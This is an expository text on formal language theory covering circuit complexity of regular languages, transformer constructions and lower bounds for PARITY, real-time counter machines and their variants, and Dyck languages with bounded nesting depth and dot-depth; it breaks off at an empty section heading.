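Every star-free language is also in AC⁰. A first-order formula defines the language, and one can turn the formula into circuits by replacing "there is a position" with an $n$-input OR gate and "for all positions" with an $n$-input AND gate. A formula with $k$ quantifiers gives circuits of fixed depth with at most $c \cdot n^{k+1}$ gates for some constant $c$. Ajtai (1983) and Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) proved that PARITY is not in AC⁰.

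Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien determined in 1992 which regular languages are in AC⁰. For a regular language, three conditions are equivalent:

- The language is in AC⁰.
- A first-order formula defines it, using the order on positions and tests of the form "position $x$ leaves remainder $i$ on division by $m$".
- For every $k$, the monoid elements that strings of length exactly $k$ represent contain no group with more than one element.

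The last condition, called quasi-aperiodicity, weakens aperiodicity by comparing only strings of equal length. It is enough to check one suitable length. Let $E_k$ be the set of elements that strings of length $k$ represent. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) defines the stable semigroup as $E_s$, where $s \ge 1$ is the smallest length with $E_s = E_{2s}$. If any $E_k$ contains a group, so does $E_s$. For $(aa)^*$, $E_1$ = {[a]} and $E_2 = E_4$ = {[ε]}, so the stable semigroup has a single element and the language is quasi-aperiodic. For PARITY, $E_1$ and $E_2$ both equal {[ε], [b]}, so the stable semigroup is the whole two-element group and the language is not quasi-aperiodic.

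A language that fails the condition cannot be in AC⁰, because its circuits could be used to count 1s modulo a prime. Suppose $E_k$ contains a group with more than one element. Then the group has an element $g$ of some prime order $p$, meaning that $g^p$ is the first positive power of $g$ equal to the identity $e$. Choose strings $u$ and $v$ of length $k$ that represent $e$ and $g$. Given a string of bits, replace each 0 by $u$ and each 1 by $v$. The result represents $g^j$, where $j$ is the number of 1s. For each of $g, \dots, g^{p-1}$, some context distinguishes it from $e$, so $p-1$ copies of the circuit can check whether the result behaves like $e$ in all these contexts. These copies would decide in AC⁰ whether the number of 1s is divisible by $p$, which is impossible for every prime $p$. In $(aa)^*$ there are no suitable $u$ and $v$, because strings of equal length represent the same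 element.

Göller and Manuel classify regular languages by the number of gates they need when depth is unlimited. This number either stays bounded, grows at least like $\log n$ and at most like $\log n \log\log n$, or grows in proportion to $n$. By their criteria, $(aa)^*$ is in the first group, TWO (at least two a's) is in the second, and PARITY is in the third.

### PARITY and transformers

PARITY was one of the first languages used to test the limits of transformers. Hahn (2020) proved two negative results about it, one of them for leftmost hard attention, where each head reads a single position. That proof adapts the method of Furst, Saxe and Sipser. Fixing some of the input symbols can force the heads to attend mostly to those symbols, so that some of the others no longer affect the output. PARITY depends on every symbol, so these transformers cannot recognize it. Hao, Angluin and Frank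 (2022) later proved that every language these transformers recognize is in AC⁰.

Strobl and colleagues identify two assumptions behind Hahn's other result, which is for soft attention. The functions the transformer applies at each position must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output changes at most in proportion to the input. The transformer must also predict symbols with probabilities that approach the correct ones as strings get longer. Soft attention with bounded scores spreads its weight over all $n$ positions, so changing one symbol moves the final vector by only order $1/n$. On long strings, the transformer must therefore give almost the same probabilities before and after the change, even though the change reverses the correct answer. This does not prevent it from being right by a tiny margin.

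Chiang and Cholak (2022) used that gap to build a two-layer transformer for PARITY. Its position encoding contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$ for position $i$ in a string of length $n$. If the string contains $k$ b's, uniform attention computes the fraction $k/n$. The position with $i/n = k/n$ is position $k$, and the sign of $(-1)^k$ shows whether $k$ is even. On babba, for example, the fraction is 3/5, so the matching position is 3, and $(-1)^3 = -1$ means that the number of b's is odd. One version of the construction keeps Hahn's continuity assumption and has only a small margin. Another gets a large margin by using layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, without the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. That version is not Lipschitz-continuous.

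The encoding $i/n$ is unusual because a position's vector changes with the length of the string. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes two constructions from 2025 that avoid this encoding but have other drawbacks. Kozachinskiy and Steifer used three layers and an encoding that depends only on $i$, but every position had to attend to the entire string, and they gave no bound on how fast the encoding grows. *The Transformer Cookbook*, by Yang and others, uses two layers and no position encoding apart from a start marker, but it uses hard attention and again omits the constant in layer normalisation.

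The 2026 paper removes these assumptions with four layers. Its transformer uses soft attention, no layer normalisation, and an encoding that depends only on $i$ and grows polynomially, and it works with or without future masking. The main difficulty is to make soft attention select position $k$ when $k$ and $k+1$ look almost alike. Assume for now that $k$ is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of $n$. Three layers then do the following:

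1. Attention gives each b the weight 1 and each a the much smaller weight $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant. This produces the number $\gamma = 10/(1+\rho)$ with $\rho = \alpha(1/k - 1/n)$, which encodes $k$.
2. Attention with weights proportional to $i^\gamma$ averages the values $i^{10}$. The result is of order $n^{10}$ and still depends on $\rho$, so a tiny difference in $\gamma$ has become a large one.
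3. This number enters the attention scores, and position $k$ now beats every other position by an amount of order at least $n^6$. Nearly all the weight falls on position $k$, where the transformer reads $(-1)^k$.

An extra layer at the start removes the assumption about $k$. It splits the string into $M$ copies, where $M$ is even. Each copy keeps only the b's at every $M$th position and gains one extra b, so it has at least one b but few enough for the method to work. The extra b's do not change the overall parity because $M$ is even. A final feedforward step combines the $M$ answers.

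Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY, even with unlimited precision. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions at which changing the symbol changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. PARITY has average sensitivity $n$. In a one-layer transformer with the last symbol fixed, each attention head outputs a ratio of sums that have a separate term for each position. The final answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem of Kane bounds the average sensitivity of such functions by $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, which is less than $n$ for long strings. This bound is nearly optimal, because one layer can compute MAJORITY (whether more than half the symbols are b's), which has average sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$.

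Sensitivity may also explain why PARITY is hard to learn. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes PARITY as extremely difficult to train to high accuracy, although suitable parameters exist, and reports the hypothesis that MAJORITY is easier because it is less sensitive. It also describes a theorem that an idealised form of training guarantees length generalisation (success on strings longer than those in training) for languages that a certain counting logic can define. That logic can compare counts of earlier positions, which is enough to define MAJORITY but not PARITY.

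*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows experimentally that the difficulty persists when the number of a's is bounded. PARITY$_k$ contains the strings with an even number of a's, up to $2k$. For $k$ from 2 to 64, trained transformers generalised well to longer strings on related counting and majority tasks, but not on PARITY$_k$. Yet each PARITY$_k$ is a left-deterministic polynomial, because it can be written with one monomial for each allowed number of a's. Membership in the smallest class therefore does not guarantee that a network of a given size learns the language, and large $k$ may require more layers than the trained network had.

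As of late 2026, soft-attention transformers can compute PARITY if their precision may grow with the input. The minimum number of layers is two with the special assumptions of the earlier constructions; without them, it is known only to be between two and four. At fixed precision and without position encodings, transformers cannot compute PARITY, because Li and Cotterell's characterisation allows only left-deterministic polynomials. The four-layer construction does not contradict this, since it uses values of order $n^{10}$, which no fixed finite set of numbers can contain for every $n$. Jerad and colleagues prove that, at fixed precision, periodic position encodings make $(aa)^*$ recognisable but not PARITY. Finding parameters that work at all lengths through ordinary training remains an unsolved problem.

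### Finding the smallest class

The tests for the classes combine into a procedure that takes a language's minimal DFA, including any dead state, and finds the smallest of the four regular classes that contains the language.

1. Apply the cycle test: delete all self-loops, then keep removing states without incoming arrows. If no states remain, the language is a left-deterministic polynomial.
2. Otherwise, compute the syntactic monoid. If $(xy)^\omega x (xy)^\omega = (xy)^\omega$ for all pairs of elements, the language is an unambiguous polynomial.
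3. Otherwise, check $x^\omega x = x^\omega$ for every element. If it always holds, the language is star-free.
4. Otherwise, the language is regular and in none of the smaller classes.

Göller and Manuel define DA by the equation in step 2. It is equivalent to the earlier three-variable equation but only has to be checked on pairs of elements.

Two similar-looking languages over {a, b} show how the procedure works. Let $L_1$ contain the strings in which adjacent symbols differ an even number of times, and let $L_2$ contain the strings in which the substring ab occurs an even number of times. The string abba has two changes of symbol but only one ab, so it is in $L_1$ but not in $L_2$.

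The minimal DFA of $L_1$ has an initial state $s$ and four states named after the first and last symbols read so far:

| State | On a | On b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $p_{aa}$ | $p_{bb}$ | yes |
| $p_{aa}$ | $p_{aa}$ | $p_{ab}$ | yes |
| $p_{ab}$ | $p_{aa}$ | $p_{ab}$ | no |
| $p_{bb}$ | $p_{ba}$ | $p_{bb}$ | yes |
| $p_{ba}$ | $p_{ba}$ | $p_{bb}$ | no |

Step 1 removes $s$ and then stops, because $p_{aa}$ and $p_{ab}$ form a cycle, as do $p_{bb}$ and $p_{ba}$. In step 2, the effect of a nonempty string depends only on its first and last symbols, so the monoid has four elements besides [ε], and each equals its own square. If neither $x$ nor $y$ is [ε], both sides of the equation begin with the first symbol of $x$ and end with the last symbol of $y$. If one of them is [ε], the equation holds because every element equals its own square. $L_1$ is therefore an unambiguous polynomial,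 and one description is

$$\varepsilon + a + b + a\Sigma^*a + b\Sigma^*b.$$

The minimal DFA of $L_2$ must remember whether the number of ab's so far is even and whether the last symbol was an a:

| State | Number of ab's | Last symbol is a | On a | On b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (initial) | even | no | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | yes |
| $q_1$ | even | yes | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | yes |
| $q_2$ | odd | no | $q_3$ | $q_2$ | no |
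| $q_3$ | odd | yes | $q_3$ | $q_0$ | no |

Step 1 removes nothing, because the four states form a cycle. The string ab takes $q_0$ to $q_2$ and $q_2$ to $q_0$, so an even number of copies of ab returns the automaton to $q_0$ and an odd number does not. The equation in step 2 therefore fails for $x$ = [ab] and $y$ = [ε], and the equation in step 3 fails for the same $x$, so $L_2$ is regular but not star-free.

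The two languages differ so much because a change from a to b must be followed by a change from b to a before another change from a to b can occur. The first and last symbols therefore determine whether the total number of changes is even, but not whether the number of changes from a to b is even, since ab and abab begin and end alike but contain one and two such changes.

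## Counter languages and equal numbers of symbols

A DFA can count up to a fixed number or modulo a fixed number, but it cannot compare two counts that may grow without limit. Recognising CNT, the language of strings $a^nb^n$ with $n \ge 1$, requires such a comparison, which a finite automaton with one integer counter can make. The counter languages, the largest of the five classes, are those that automata with any fixed number of counters can recognise.

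### Counter machines

The standard definition comes from Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg (1968), in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages*. A $k$-counter machine has a finite set $Q$ of states, with an initial state and some accepting states, and $k$ counters that each hold an integer and start at 0. Two functions specify what it does at each step:

$$\delta: Q \times \Sigma \times \{0,1\}^k \to Q, \qquad u: Q \times \Sigma \times \{0,1\}^k \to \{-1, 0, +1\}^k.$$

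The first function gives the next state, and the second gives the change to each counter. Both depend on the current state, the symbol the machine reads, and $k$ bits that record which counters hold zero. The machine can read its counters only through these zero tests, so it cannot directly distinguish a 5 from a 6. It accepts a string if the run ends in an accepting state.

In the 1968 paper, a counter machine can also take steps that read no symbol. A machine works in real time if it reads exactly one symbol at every step. Here, a counter language is a language that some counter machine recognises in real time.

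The state alone decides acceptance, so the machine cannot test a counter after the last symbol. A machine for CNT can avoid this problem by not counting the first a. After $n$ a's its counter holds $n-1$, so if the string is in CNT, the counter reaches zero just before the last b.

| State | On a | On b, if the counter is zero | On b, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ (initial) | go to $q_a$ | dead | cannot occur |
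| $q_a$ | stay, add 1 | go to done | go to $q_b$, subtract 1 |
| $q_b$ | dead | go to done | stay, subtract 1 |
| done (accepting) | dead | dead | cannot occur |

On aaabbb, the machine accepts:

| Symbol | | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | $q_0$ | $q_a$ | $q_a$ | $q_a$ | $q_b$ | $q_b$ | done |
| Counter afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On aabbb, it reaches the accepting state one symbol too early:

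| Symbol | | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | $q_0$ | $q_a$ | $q_a$ | $q_b$ | done | dead |
| Counter afterwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Strict inclusion of the regular languages

A DFA is a counter machine with no counters, so every regular language is a counter language. The converse is false, since CNT is a counter language but not regular. Appending $b^i$ to $a^i$ gives a string in CNT, but appending it to $a^j$ does not if $j \ne i$. A DFA for CNT would therefore need a different state for each of the strings $a, aa, aaa, \dots$, which is impossible with finitely many states (this is an instance of the Myhill-Nerode theorem).

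Counting futures also shows what counter machines cannot do. Suppose that only continuations of length at most $n$ matter. A counter that holds $n$ or more cannot reach zero in time for any of the tests during those steps, so all such values are equivalent. Fischer and colleagues show that a machine can keep the signs of its counters in its state, which leaves only non-negative numbers in the counters. If the resulting machine has $q$ states and $k$ counters, continuations of length at most $n$ can separate at most

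$$q\,(n+1)^k$$

strings from one another. For a DFA this bound is the constant $q$, and for a counter machine it grows polynomially with $n$.

The degree of the polynomial depends on the number of counters, and each additional counter makes more languages recognisable. One language that shows this contains strings with $k+1$ blocks of a's, separated by b's, followed by a symbol that names one block and then a copy of that block. With two blocks, aaabaa1aaa is in the language because the symbol 1 names the first block, which has three a's. A machine with one counter per block recognises this language. If each block has between 1 and $h$ a's, there are $h^{k+1}$ possible sequences of blocks, and continuations of length at most $h+1$ separate them all. A machine with $q$ states and only $k$ counters can separate at most $q(h+2)^k$ strings using continuations of that length, which is too few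 when $h$ is large.

### Why the definition limits time

If the number of steps is unlimited, a counter machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Minsky (1961) proved this in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"* for machines that can move their two tapes but not write on them. Each tape's distance from its end serves as a counter.

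The simulation of a Turing machine is easiest to explain starting with three counters. A Turing machine has a finite control and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If there are $m$ possible symbols, the tape to the left of the head gives the digits of a number in base $m$, with the digit nearest the head as the units digit. The tape to the right likewise gives a second number. To move the head one square to the right, the counter machine multiplies the left number by $m$ and adds the symbol just written. It then divides the right number by $m$, and the remainder is the next symbol under the head. The machine uses the third counter to do this arithmetic. To multiply by $m$, for instance, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the counter holding the number and adds $m$ to the third counter, until the first counter reaches zero.

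Two counters can replace the three by storing the values $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the single number $2^a3^b5^c$. *Minsky Did Theory* (2009) describes this method with four values. Adding 1 to $a$ means doubling the number, and $a$ is zero exactly when the number is odd. The second counter provides working space for multiplication and division. *Minsky the Theorist* (2016) explains that a single counter is not enough, because it is a restricted kind of stack and an algorithm can decide whether a one-stack machine halts.

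The simulation is extremely slow. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 10, the combined number is $30^{10}$, or about 590 trillion, and adding 1 to $a$ takes at least that many steps. But with no time limit, two counters would be enough to decide every language that any algorithm can decide, so limiting a machine to counters would not restrict the class.

In real time, counter machines cannot recognise palindromes with a marked centre, the strings $wcw^R$ where $w$ is a string over {a, b} and $w^R$ is its reversal. Two different strings $w$ of the same length must leave the machine in different configurations (combinations of state and counter values). After $m$ symbols, a machine with $q$ states and $k$ counters has at most $q(2m+1)^k$ configurations, because no counter has moved further than $m$ from zero. A machine with ten states and three counters therefore has at most 689,210 configurations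 after 20 symbols, fewer than the 1,048,576 strings of that length. Fischer and colleagues prove that a machine with $k$ counters needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2k}$ steps for this language on inputs of length $n$.

A counter machine can recognise more languages with a little extra time. Let $K$ contain the strings made of blocks $a^nb^m$ with $0 < n \le m$, and let $K'$ contain the strings made of blocks with $n \ge m > 0$. One counter recognises $K$ in real time. It counts up on a's and down on b's, stops at zero, and must be at zero when the next block begins. In $K'$, a block with more a's than b's leaves a remainder in the counter, and the next block begins before the machine can clear it. A machine that may take $2n$ steps on a string of length $n$ can empty its counter between blocks.

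Fischer and colleagues prove that no real-time counter machine recognizes $K'$, however many counters it has. They choose the block lengths so that each block leaves one more counter too far from zero to return to it soon. Once all $k$ counters are that far from zero, the machine behaves like a DFA for long enough to get the next comparison wrong. Since $K'$ is $K$ reversed with a and b exchanged, the counter languages are not closed under reversal. They are not closed under the Kleene star either, because one counter can check a single block of $K'$ in real time. They are closed under union, intersection and complement, since a machine can simulate several others in parallel, using separate counters for each.

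Li and Cotterell define counter languages as those recognized by finite automata with a number of counters, and state no time limit. Counter languages strictly include the regular languages with or without a time limit, because a DFA and the machine for CNT both run in real time, and the proof that CNT is not regular does not involve counter machines. Some results about transformers use machines without a time limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), for example, starts from a machine with one counter for the number of occurrences of each input symbol and three more for the computation.

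### Comparison with context-free languages

CNT is also a standard example of a context-free language. Context-free languages are generated by grammars whose rules, such as $S \to aSb$, replace one symbol by a string regardless of what surrounds it. Nondeterministic finite automata with a stack recognise the same languages.

The language $a^nb^nc^n$ is a counter language but is not context-free. One counter goes up on a's and down on b's, a second goes up on b's and down on c's, and the states check the order of the symbols. The pumping lemma shows that the language is not context-free. By the lemma, every long enough string in a context-free language contains a stretch of bounded length with two segments, not both empty, that can be repeated equally often without leaving the language. If $n$ is larger than the bound, such a stretch contains at most two of the three symbols. Repeating the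 segments then increases the number of one or two symbols but not all three, so the result is not in the language.

The second counter is necessary, because a real-time machine with one counter recognises only context-free languages. The marked palindromes are context-free, since a stack can store the first half and compare it with the second, but they are not a counter language. Therefore, neither class contains the other, as Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) note in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*.

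A counter can sometimes check nested structure without storing it. In prefix notation an operator comes before its arguments, so ∧∨011 means (0 or 1) and 1. To check that an expression is well formed, a machine adds 1 for each two-argument operator and subtracts 1 for each value. On ∧∨011 the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 0 and −1. An expression is well formed exactly when the total first reaches −1 at the last symbol.

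However, Merrill (2020) proves in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* that counter machines cannot evaluate these expressions. There are $2^p$ strings of $p$ operators, and each combines the next $p+1$ values in a different way. A machine would therefore need a different configuration after reading each string, but the number of configurations a counter machine can reach grows only polynomially with $p$.

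### MAJORITY

MAJORITY, the language of strings over {a, b} with more b's than a's, also needs one counter. Let $d$ be the number of b's minus the number of a's. A zero test cannot distinguish positive $d$ from negative $d$, so the state has to record this. The counter holds $d - 1$ in the accepting state "ahead" and $-d$ in the initial state "not ahead".

| State | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| not ahead | add 1 | if zero, go to "ahead"; otherwise subtract 1 |
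| ahead (accepting) | if zero, go to "not ahead"; otherwise subtract 1 | add 1 |

On babba, the machine is ahead after every symbol except the second. Its counter values after the five symbols are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and it accepts.

MAJORITY is not regular, because $b^ja^i$ is in the language for $i < j$ and $b^ia^i$ is not. It is much harder than CNT for Boolean circuits. CNT contains exactly one string of each even length, which a circuit can check with a single AND gate and some NOT gates, whereas MAJORITY, like PARITY, is not in AC⁰.

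In the machine for CNT, the counter rises once and then falls, while the counter for MAJORITY can switch between rising and falling any number of times. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* uses a restricted type of counter automaton in which the number of these switches has a fixed limit. It translates programs in part of C-RASP, a language for modelling transformers, into these automata.

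### Variants in research on neural networks

Merrill studies counter machines because an idealised LSTM resembles a finite automaton that uses its memory cells as counters. The LSTM is a type of neural network that was widely used for language before the transformer. Merrill cites the 1968 definition for the "general counter machine", which works in real time, but the machine differs from that definition in three ways. It may add any fixed integer to a counter in one step, use zero tests after the last symbol to decide acceptance, and reset a counter to zero.

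The first two changes add no languages. A machine can simulate changes of up to $c$ per step by storing the counter's value divided by $c$, rounded down, and keeping the remainder in its state. A similar method replaces the final zero test. The counter holds half the true value, rounded down, and the state holds the remainder. The machine can then detect a true value of 0 or 1, and so determine whether the next step will produce zero.

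Allowing resets adds languages to the class. Fischer and colleagues point out that one counter with a reset instruction recognises $K'$ in real time. Bhattamishra and colleagues and *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) use Merrill's definition, so their class of counter languages is slightly larger than the 1968 class.

Merrill also considers more restricted machines. The stateless machine has only one state, but its counter updates still depend on zero tests. It loses no computational power, because extra counters that hold 0 or 1 can encode the state. For PARITY, one such counter switches between 0 and 1 on every b, and the machine accepts if the counter ends at 0.

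Merrill's "simplified" machine keeps its states, but its counter updates depend only on the input symbol and are limited to −1, 0, +1 or a reset. It still recognises every regular language, and CNT, but not $a^mb^{2m}$. A counter that rises on a's and falls on b's reaches zero after $m$ b's and then keeps falling, so no zero test can detect the $2m$th b. The 1968 machine can recognise this language by subtracting 1 on every second b.

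Bhattamishra and colleagues restrict both the counter updates and the state. In their simplified and stateless machine, each symbol always changes the counters by the same amounts, and the state depends only on the most recent symbol. These restrictions suit a simple transformer construction in which every position attends equally to all symbols up to and including its own. The average of those symbols' updates to a counter is the counter's value divided by the number of symbols, so it is zero exactly when the counter is and does not depend on the order of the symbols.

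The machine's answer depends only on the last symbol and on which counters end at zero, so it cannot recognize PARITY. If each b adds $m$ to a counter, the counter holds $m$ after b and $2m$ after bb, and these are either both zero or both nonzero. The machine therefore gives the same answer for b and bb, although only bb is in PARITY. It cannot recognize CNT either, because aabb and abab end with the same symbol and contain the same number of each symbol.

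This machine cannot recognise even FIRST, the language of strings that begin with b, because it cannot distinguish bab from abb. It does recognise LAST, the strings that end with b, and the non-regular language of strings with equally many a's and b's in any order. The class of languages it recognises is therefore incomparable with each of the four regular classes. The class also excludes MAJORITY. If $N$ is larger than any amount the machine adds or subtracts, the only counters at zero after either $a^{N+1}b^N$ or $a^Nb^{N+1}$ are those that neither symbol changes, so the machine cannot distinguish the two strings.

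*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) uses a version that also ignores the last symbol. Whether this version accepts a string depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so it cannot recognise LAST or $(ab)^*$.

| Real-time machine | Counter updates depend on | Next state depends on | PARITY | CNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | state, symbol, zero tests | state, symbol, zero tests | yes | yes |
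| Merrill, general (with resets) | state, symbol, zero tests | state, symbol, zero tests | yes | yes |
| Merrill, stateless | symbol, zero tests | only one state | yes | yes |
| Merrill, simplified | symbol | state, symbol, zero tests | yes | yes |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | symbol | symbol | no | no |
| Chiang and colleagues | symbol | only one state | no | no |

The counter languages include all regular languages under the first four definitions but not under the last two. Li and Cotterell's definition keeps the full finite automaton, so the inclusion holds in their sequence of classes.

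## Dyck languages at each nesting depth

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same kind and no two pairs cross. For example, ([]()) is balanced and ([)] is not. The balanced strings over $k$ kinds of brackets form the Dyck language DYCK-$k$. A context-free grammar generates it with the rules

$$X \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; \langle_i\, X\, \rangle_i\, X \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k).$$

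The depth at a point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. DYCK-($k$,$D$) contains the strings of DYCK-$k$ whose depth never exceeds $D$. In ([]()), the depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the string is in DYCK-(2,2) but not in DYCK-(2,1).

With only one kind of bracket, we can write a for the opening bracket and b for the closing one. Then DYCK-(1,1) is $(ab)^*$ and DYCK-(1,2) is $(a(ab)^*b)^*$, and each further level puts the previous language between a and b in the same way. The family occupies several levels of the chain of classes, but not all of them:

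| Language | Smallest of the five classes that contains it |
|---|---|
| DYCK-($k$,0), which contains only ε | left-deterministic polynomials |
| DYCK-($k$,$D$) with $D \ge 1$ | star-free languages |
| DYCK-1 | counter languages |
| DYCK-$k$ with $k \ge 2$ | none, if counter machines work in real time |

### Depth 1

The language $(ab)^*$ is star-free, because it contains exactly the strings that do not begin with b, do not end with a and do not contain aa or bb. It is not a polynomial of any kind. The equation $(xyz)^\omega y (xyz)^\omega = (xyz)^\omega$, which holds for all unambiguous polynomials, excludes every DYCK-($k$,$D$) with $D \ge 1$ from their class. Let a and b be one of the kinds of brackets. If $x$ is empty, $y = a$ and $z = b$, the two sides become

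$$(ab)^n\, a\, (ab)^n \quad\text{and}\quad (ab)^n.$$

The string on the right never nests deeper than 1, so it is in the language. The one on the left has one more a than b, so it is unbalanced at any depth limit.

A formula for $(ab)^*$ needs only the operators P ("at some earlier position") and Y ("at the previous position"):

$$\neg\mathbf{P}(b \wedge \neg\mathbf{Y}\,a) \;\wedge\; \neg\mathbf{P}(a \wedge \mathbf{Y}\,a) \;\wedge\; \neg\mathbf{Y}\,a.$$

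In words, every b comes directly after an a, no a comes directly after another a, and the string does not end with a.

Li and Cotterell (2026) show that P and Y are not enough for depth 2. In the minimal DFA of $(a(ab)^*b)^*$, the string ab leads from depth 0 back to depth 0 and from depth 1 back to depth 1, so a string can contain runs of ab of any length at either depth. A formula can use Y to find the steps between the two depths, since a step up produces aa and a step down produces bb. These steps must alternate, but a formula cannot use P to check this across gaps of arbitrary length.

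### Greater depths

The minimal DFA of DYCK-(1,$D$) has one state for each depth from 0 to $D$, plus a dead state. The symbol a raises the depth by 1 and b lowers it by 1, and the DFA goes to the dead state if the depth would leave this range. Only the depth-0 state is accepting. No two states are equivalent, because the only string of b's accepted from depth $i$ is $b^i$, and none is accepted from the dead state.

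To prove that the language is star-free, we show that no string, read repeatedly, takes this DFA around a cycle of two or more states. Suppose a string $w$ contains $h$ more a's than b's. If $h$ is not zero, each reading of $w$ changes the depth by $h$, so the DFA is in the dead state after at most $D+1$ readings. If $h$ is zero, reading $w$ either leads to the dead state or returns the DFA to the depth where it started, so there is no such cycle in this case either.

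With several kinds of brackets, the DFA's states must also record the kind of each open bracket. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a DFA whose states are the possible lists of unclosed brackets. There are $1 + k + \dots + k^D$ such lists, or seven for DYCK-(2,2).

These languages are star-free too. As before, a string $w$ can take the DFA around a cycle only if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. Reading $w$ then removes some number $j$ of brackets from the end of the list and adds $j$ others, and $w$ alone determines which brackets these are. A second reading has to remove the brackets that the first one added. If it can, it puts the same brackets back, so the list no longer changes. Otherwise, the DFA goes to the dead state. For example, the string ]( turns the list [ into the list (, and a second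 ]( fails because ] does not match (.

For one kind of bracket, we can also write out star-free expressions, each using the expressions for smaller depths. For depth 2,

$$(a(ab)^*b)^* = \big((ab)^*b\Sigma^* + \Sigma^*a(ab)^* + \Sigma^*a(ab)^*aa\Sigma^* + \Sigma^*b(ba)^*bb\Sigma^*\big)^c.$$

No string in the language matches any of the four patterns, because each describes a depth that falls below 0, a bracket that stays open, or a rise or fall of 3. Conversely, every string outside the language matches at least one of them:

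- If the depth rises or falls by 3 anywhere in the string, the shortest stretch in which it does so matches $a(ab)^*aa$ or $b(ba)^*bb$.
- Otherwise, the highest and lowest depths differ by at most 2. If the depth reaches −1, it never exceeds 1, so the part of the string before the first −1 is in $(ab)^*$. The next symbol is b, so the string matches the first pattern.
- If the depth never falls below 0 but ends at some $h > 0$, consider the last time it is $h-1$. The next symbol is a, and from then on the depth is always $h$ or $h+1$, so the rest of the string is in $(ab)^*$. The string therefore matches the second pattern.

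### Dot-depth

In the expression for depth 2, the expression for depth 1 is inside a concatenation, which is itself inside a further complement. Cohen and Brzozowski introduced a measure of this kind of nesting in 1971. It is called dot-depth because a dot is a common symbol for concatenation. In *The dot-depth hierarchy, 45 years later*, Pin (2016) defines level 0 as the finite languages and their complements. Level $n+1$ contains every language that can be built by concatenating languages from level $n$ and then applying union, intersection and complement. The dot-depth of a star-free language is the lowest level that contains it.

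DYCK-(1,$D$) has dot-depth at most $D$, because the method for depth 2 works in general. Writing $B_i$ for DYCK-(1,$i$), the shortest stretches in which the depth rises by $D+1$ form the language

$$a\,B_{D-1}\,a\,B_{D-2}\,a \cdots a\,B_0\,a.$$

The corresponding falls have the same form with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The other two patterns become $B_{D-1}b\Sigma^*$ and $\Sigma^*aB_{D-1}$. All four are concatenations of languages from level $D-1$, so their union and its complement are in level $D$.

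Knast and Brzozowski (1978) proved in *The dot-depth hierarchy of star-free languages is infinite* that each level of the hierarchy contains languages the previous one lacks. Pin gives DYCK-(1,$D$) as an example of a language with dot-depth exactly $D$, so each additional level of brackets requires another alternation between concatenation and complement. Thomas later showed that a language has dot-depth at most $n \ge 1$ exactly when it can be defined by combining first-order formulas that each have at most $n$ alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" quantifiers, provided the logic can also test for neighbouring, first and last positions.

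Dot-depth does not follow the order of the five classes. $(ab)^*$ has dot-depth 1 but is not an unambiguous polynomial. Over {a, b, c}, the language $c^*a\Sigma^*$, in which the first symbol other than c is an a, is a left-deterministic polynomial but has dot-depth 2. According to Pin, languages of dot-depth 1 are combinations of patterns $u_0\Sigma^*u_1\Sigma^*\cdots\Sigma^*u_m$ with fixed strings $u_i$. If long runs of c's separate all the a's and b's in a string, each $u_i$ can cover at most one a or b. If a and b also alternate often enough, the patterns cannot distinguish strings in which a comes first from strings in which b does.

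### Unbounded depth

DYCK-1 is not regular, for the same reason as CNT: each of the strings $a, aa, aaa, \dots$ needs a different number of b's to complete it. One counter is enough, as Bhattamishra and colleagues note. Much as in the machine for CNT, the counter leaves out the outermost open bracket, so it holds the depth minus 1 while any bracket is open:

| State | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| balanced (initial, accepting) | go to "open" | dead |
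| open | add 1 | if zero, go to "balanced"; otherwise subtract 1 |

DYCK-2, the Dyck language with two kinds of brackets, is context-free but not a real-time counter language. The argument is the same as for palindromes with a marked centre. Each of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ opening brackets requires a different sequence of closing brackets, but a machine with any fixed number of counters can reach only polynomially many configurations in $n$ steps. This bound stays polynomial even if the machine can reset counters to zero. Without a time limit, two counters are enough to recognise DYCK-2, because they can simulate any Turing machine.

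The difficulty comes from the order in which the brackets must close. Bhattamishra and colleagues also study Shuffle-Dyck languages, in which each kind of bracket must be balanced separately but different kinds may cross, so ([)] is allowed. A machine with one counter for each kind recognises such a language in real time. But with two or more kinds of brackets, the language is not context-free. If it were, its strings of the form $(^m\,[^n\,)^m\,]^n$ would also form a context-free language, which the pumping lemma rules out.

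### Brackets as a model of syntax

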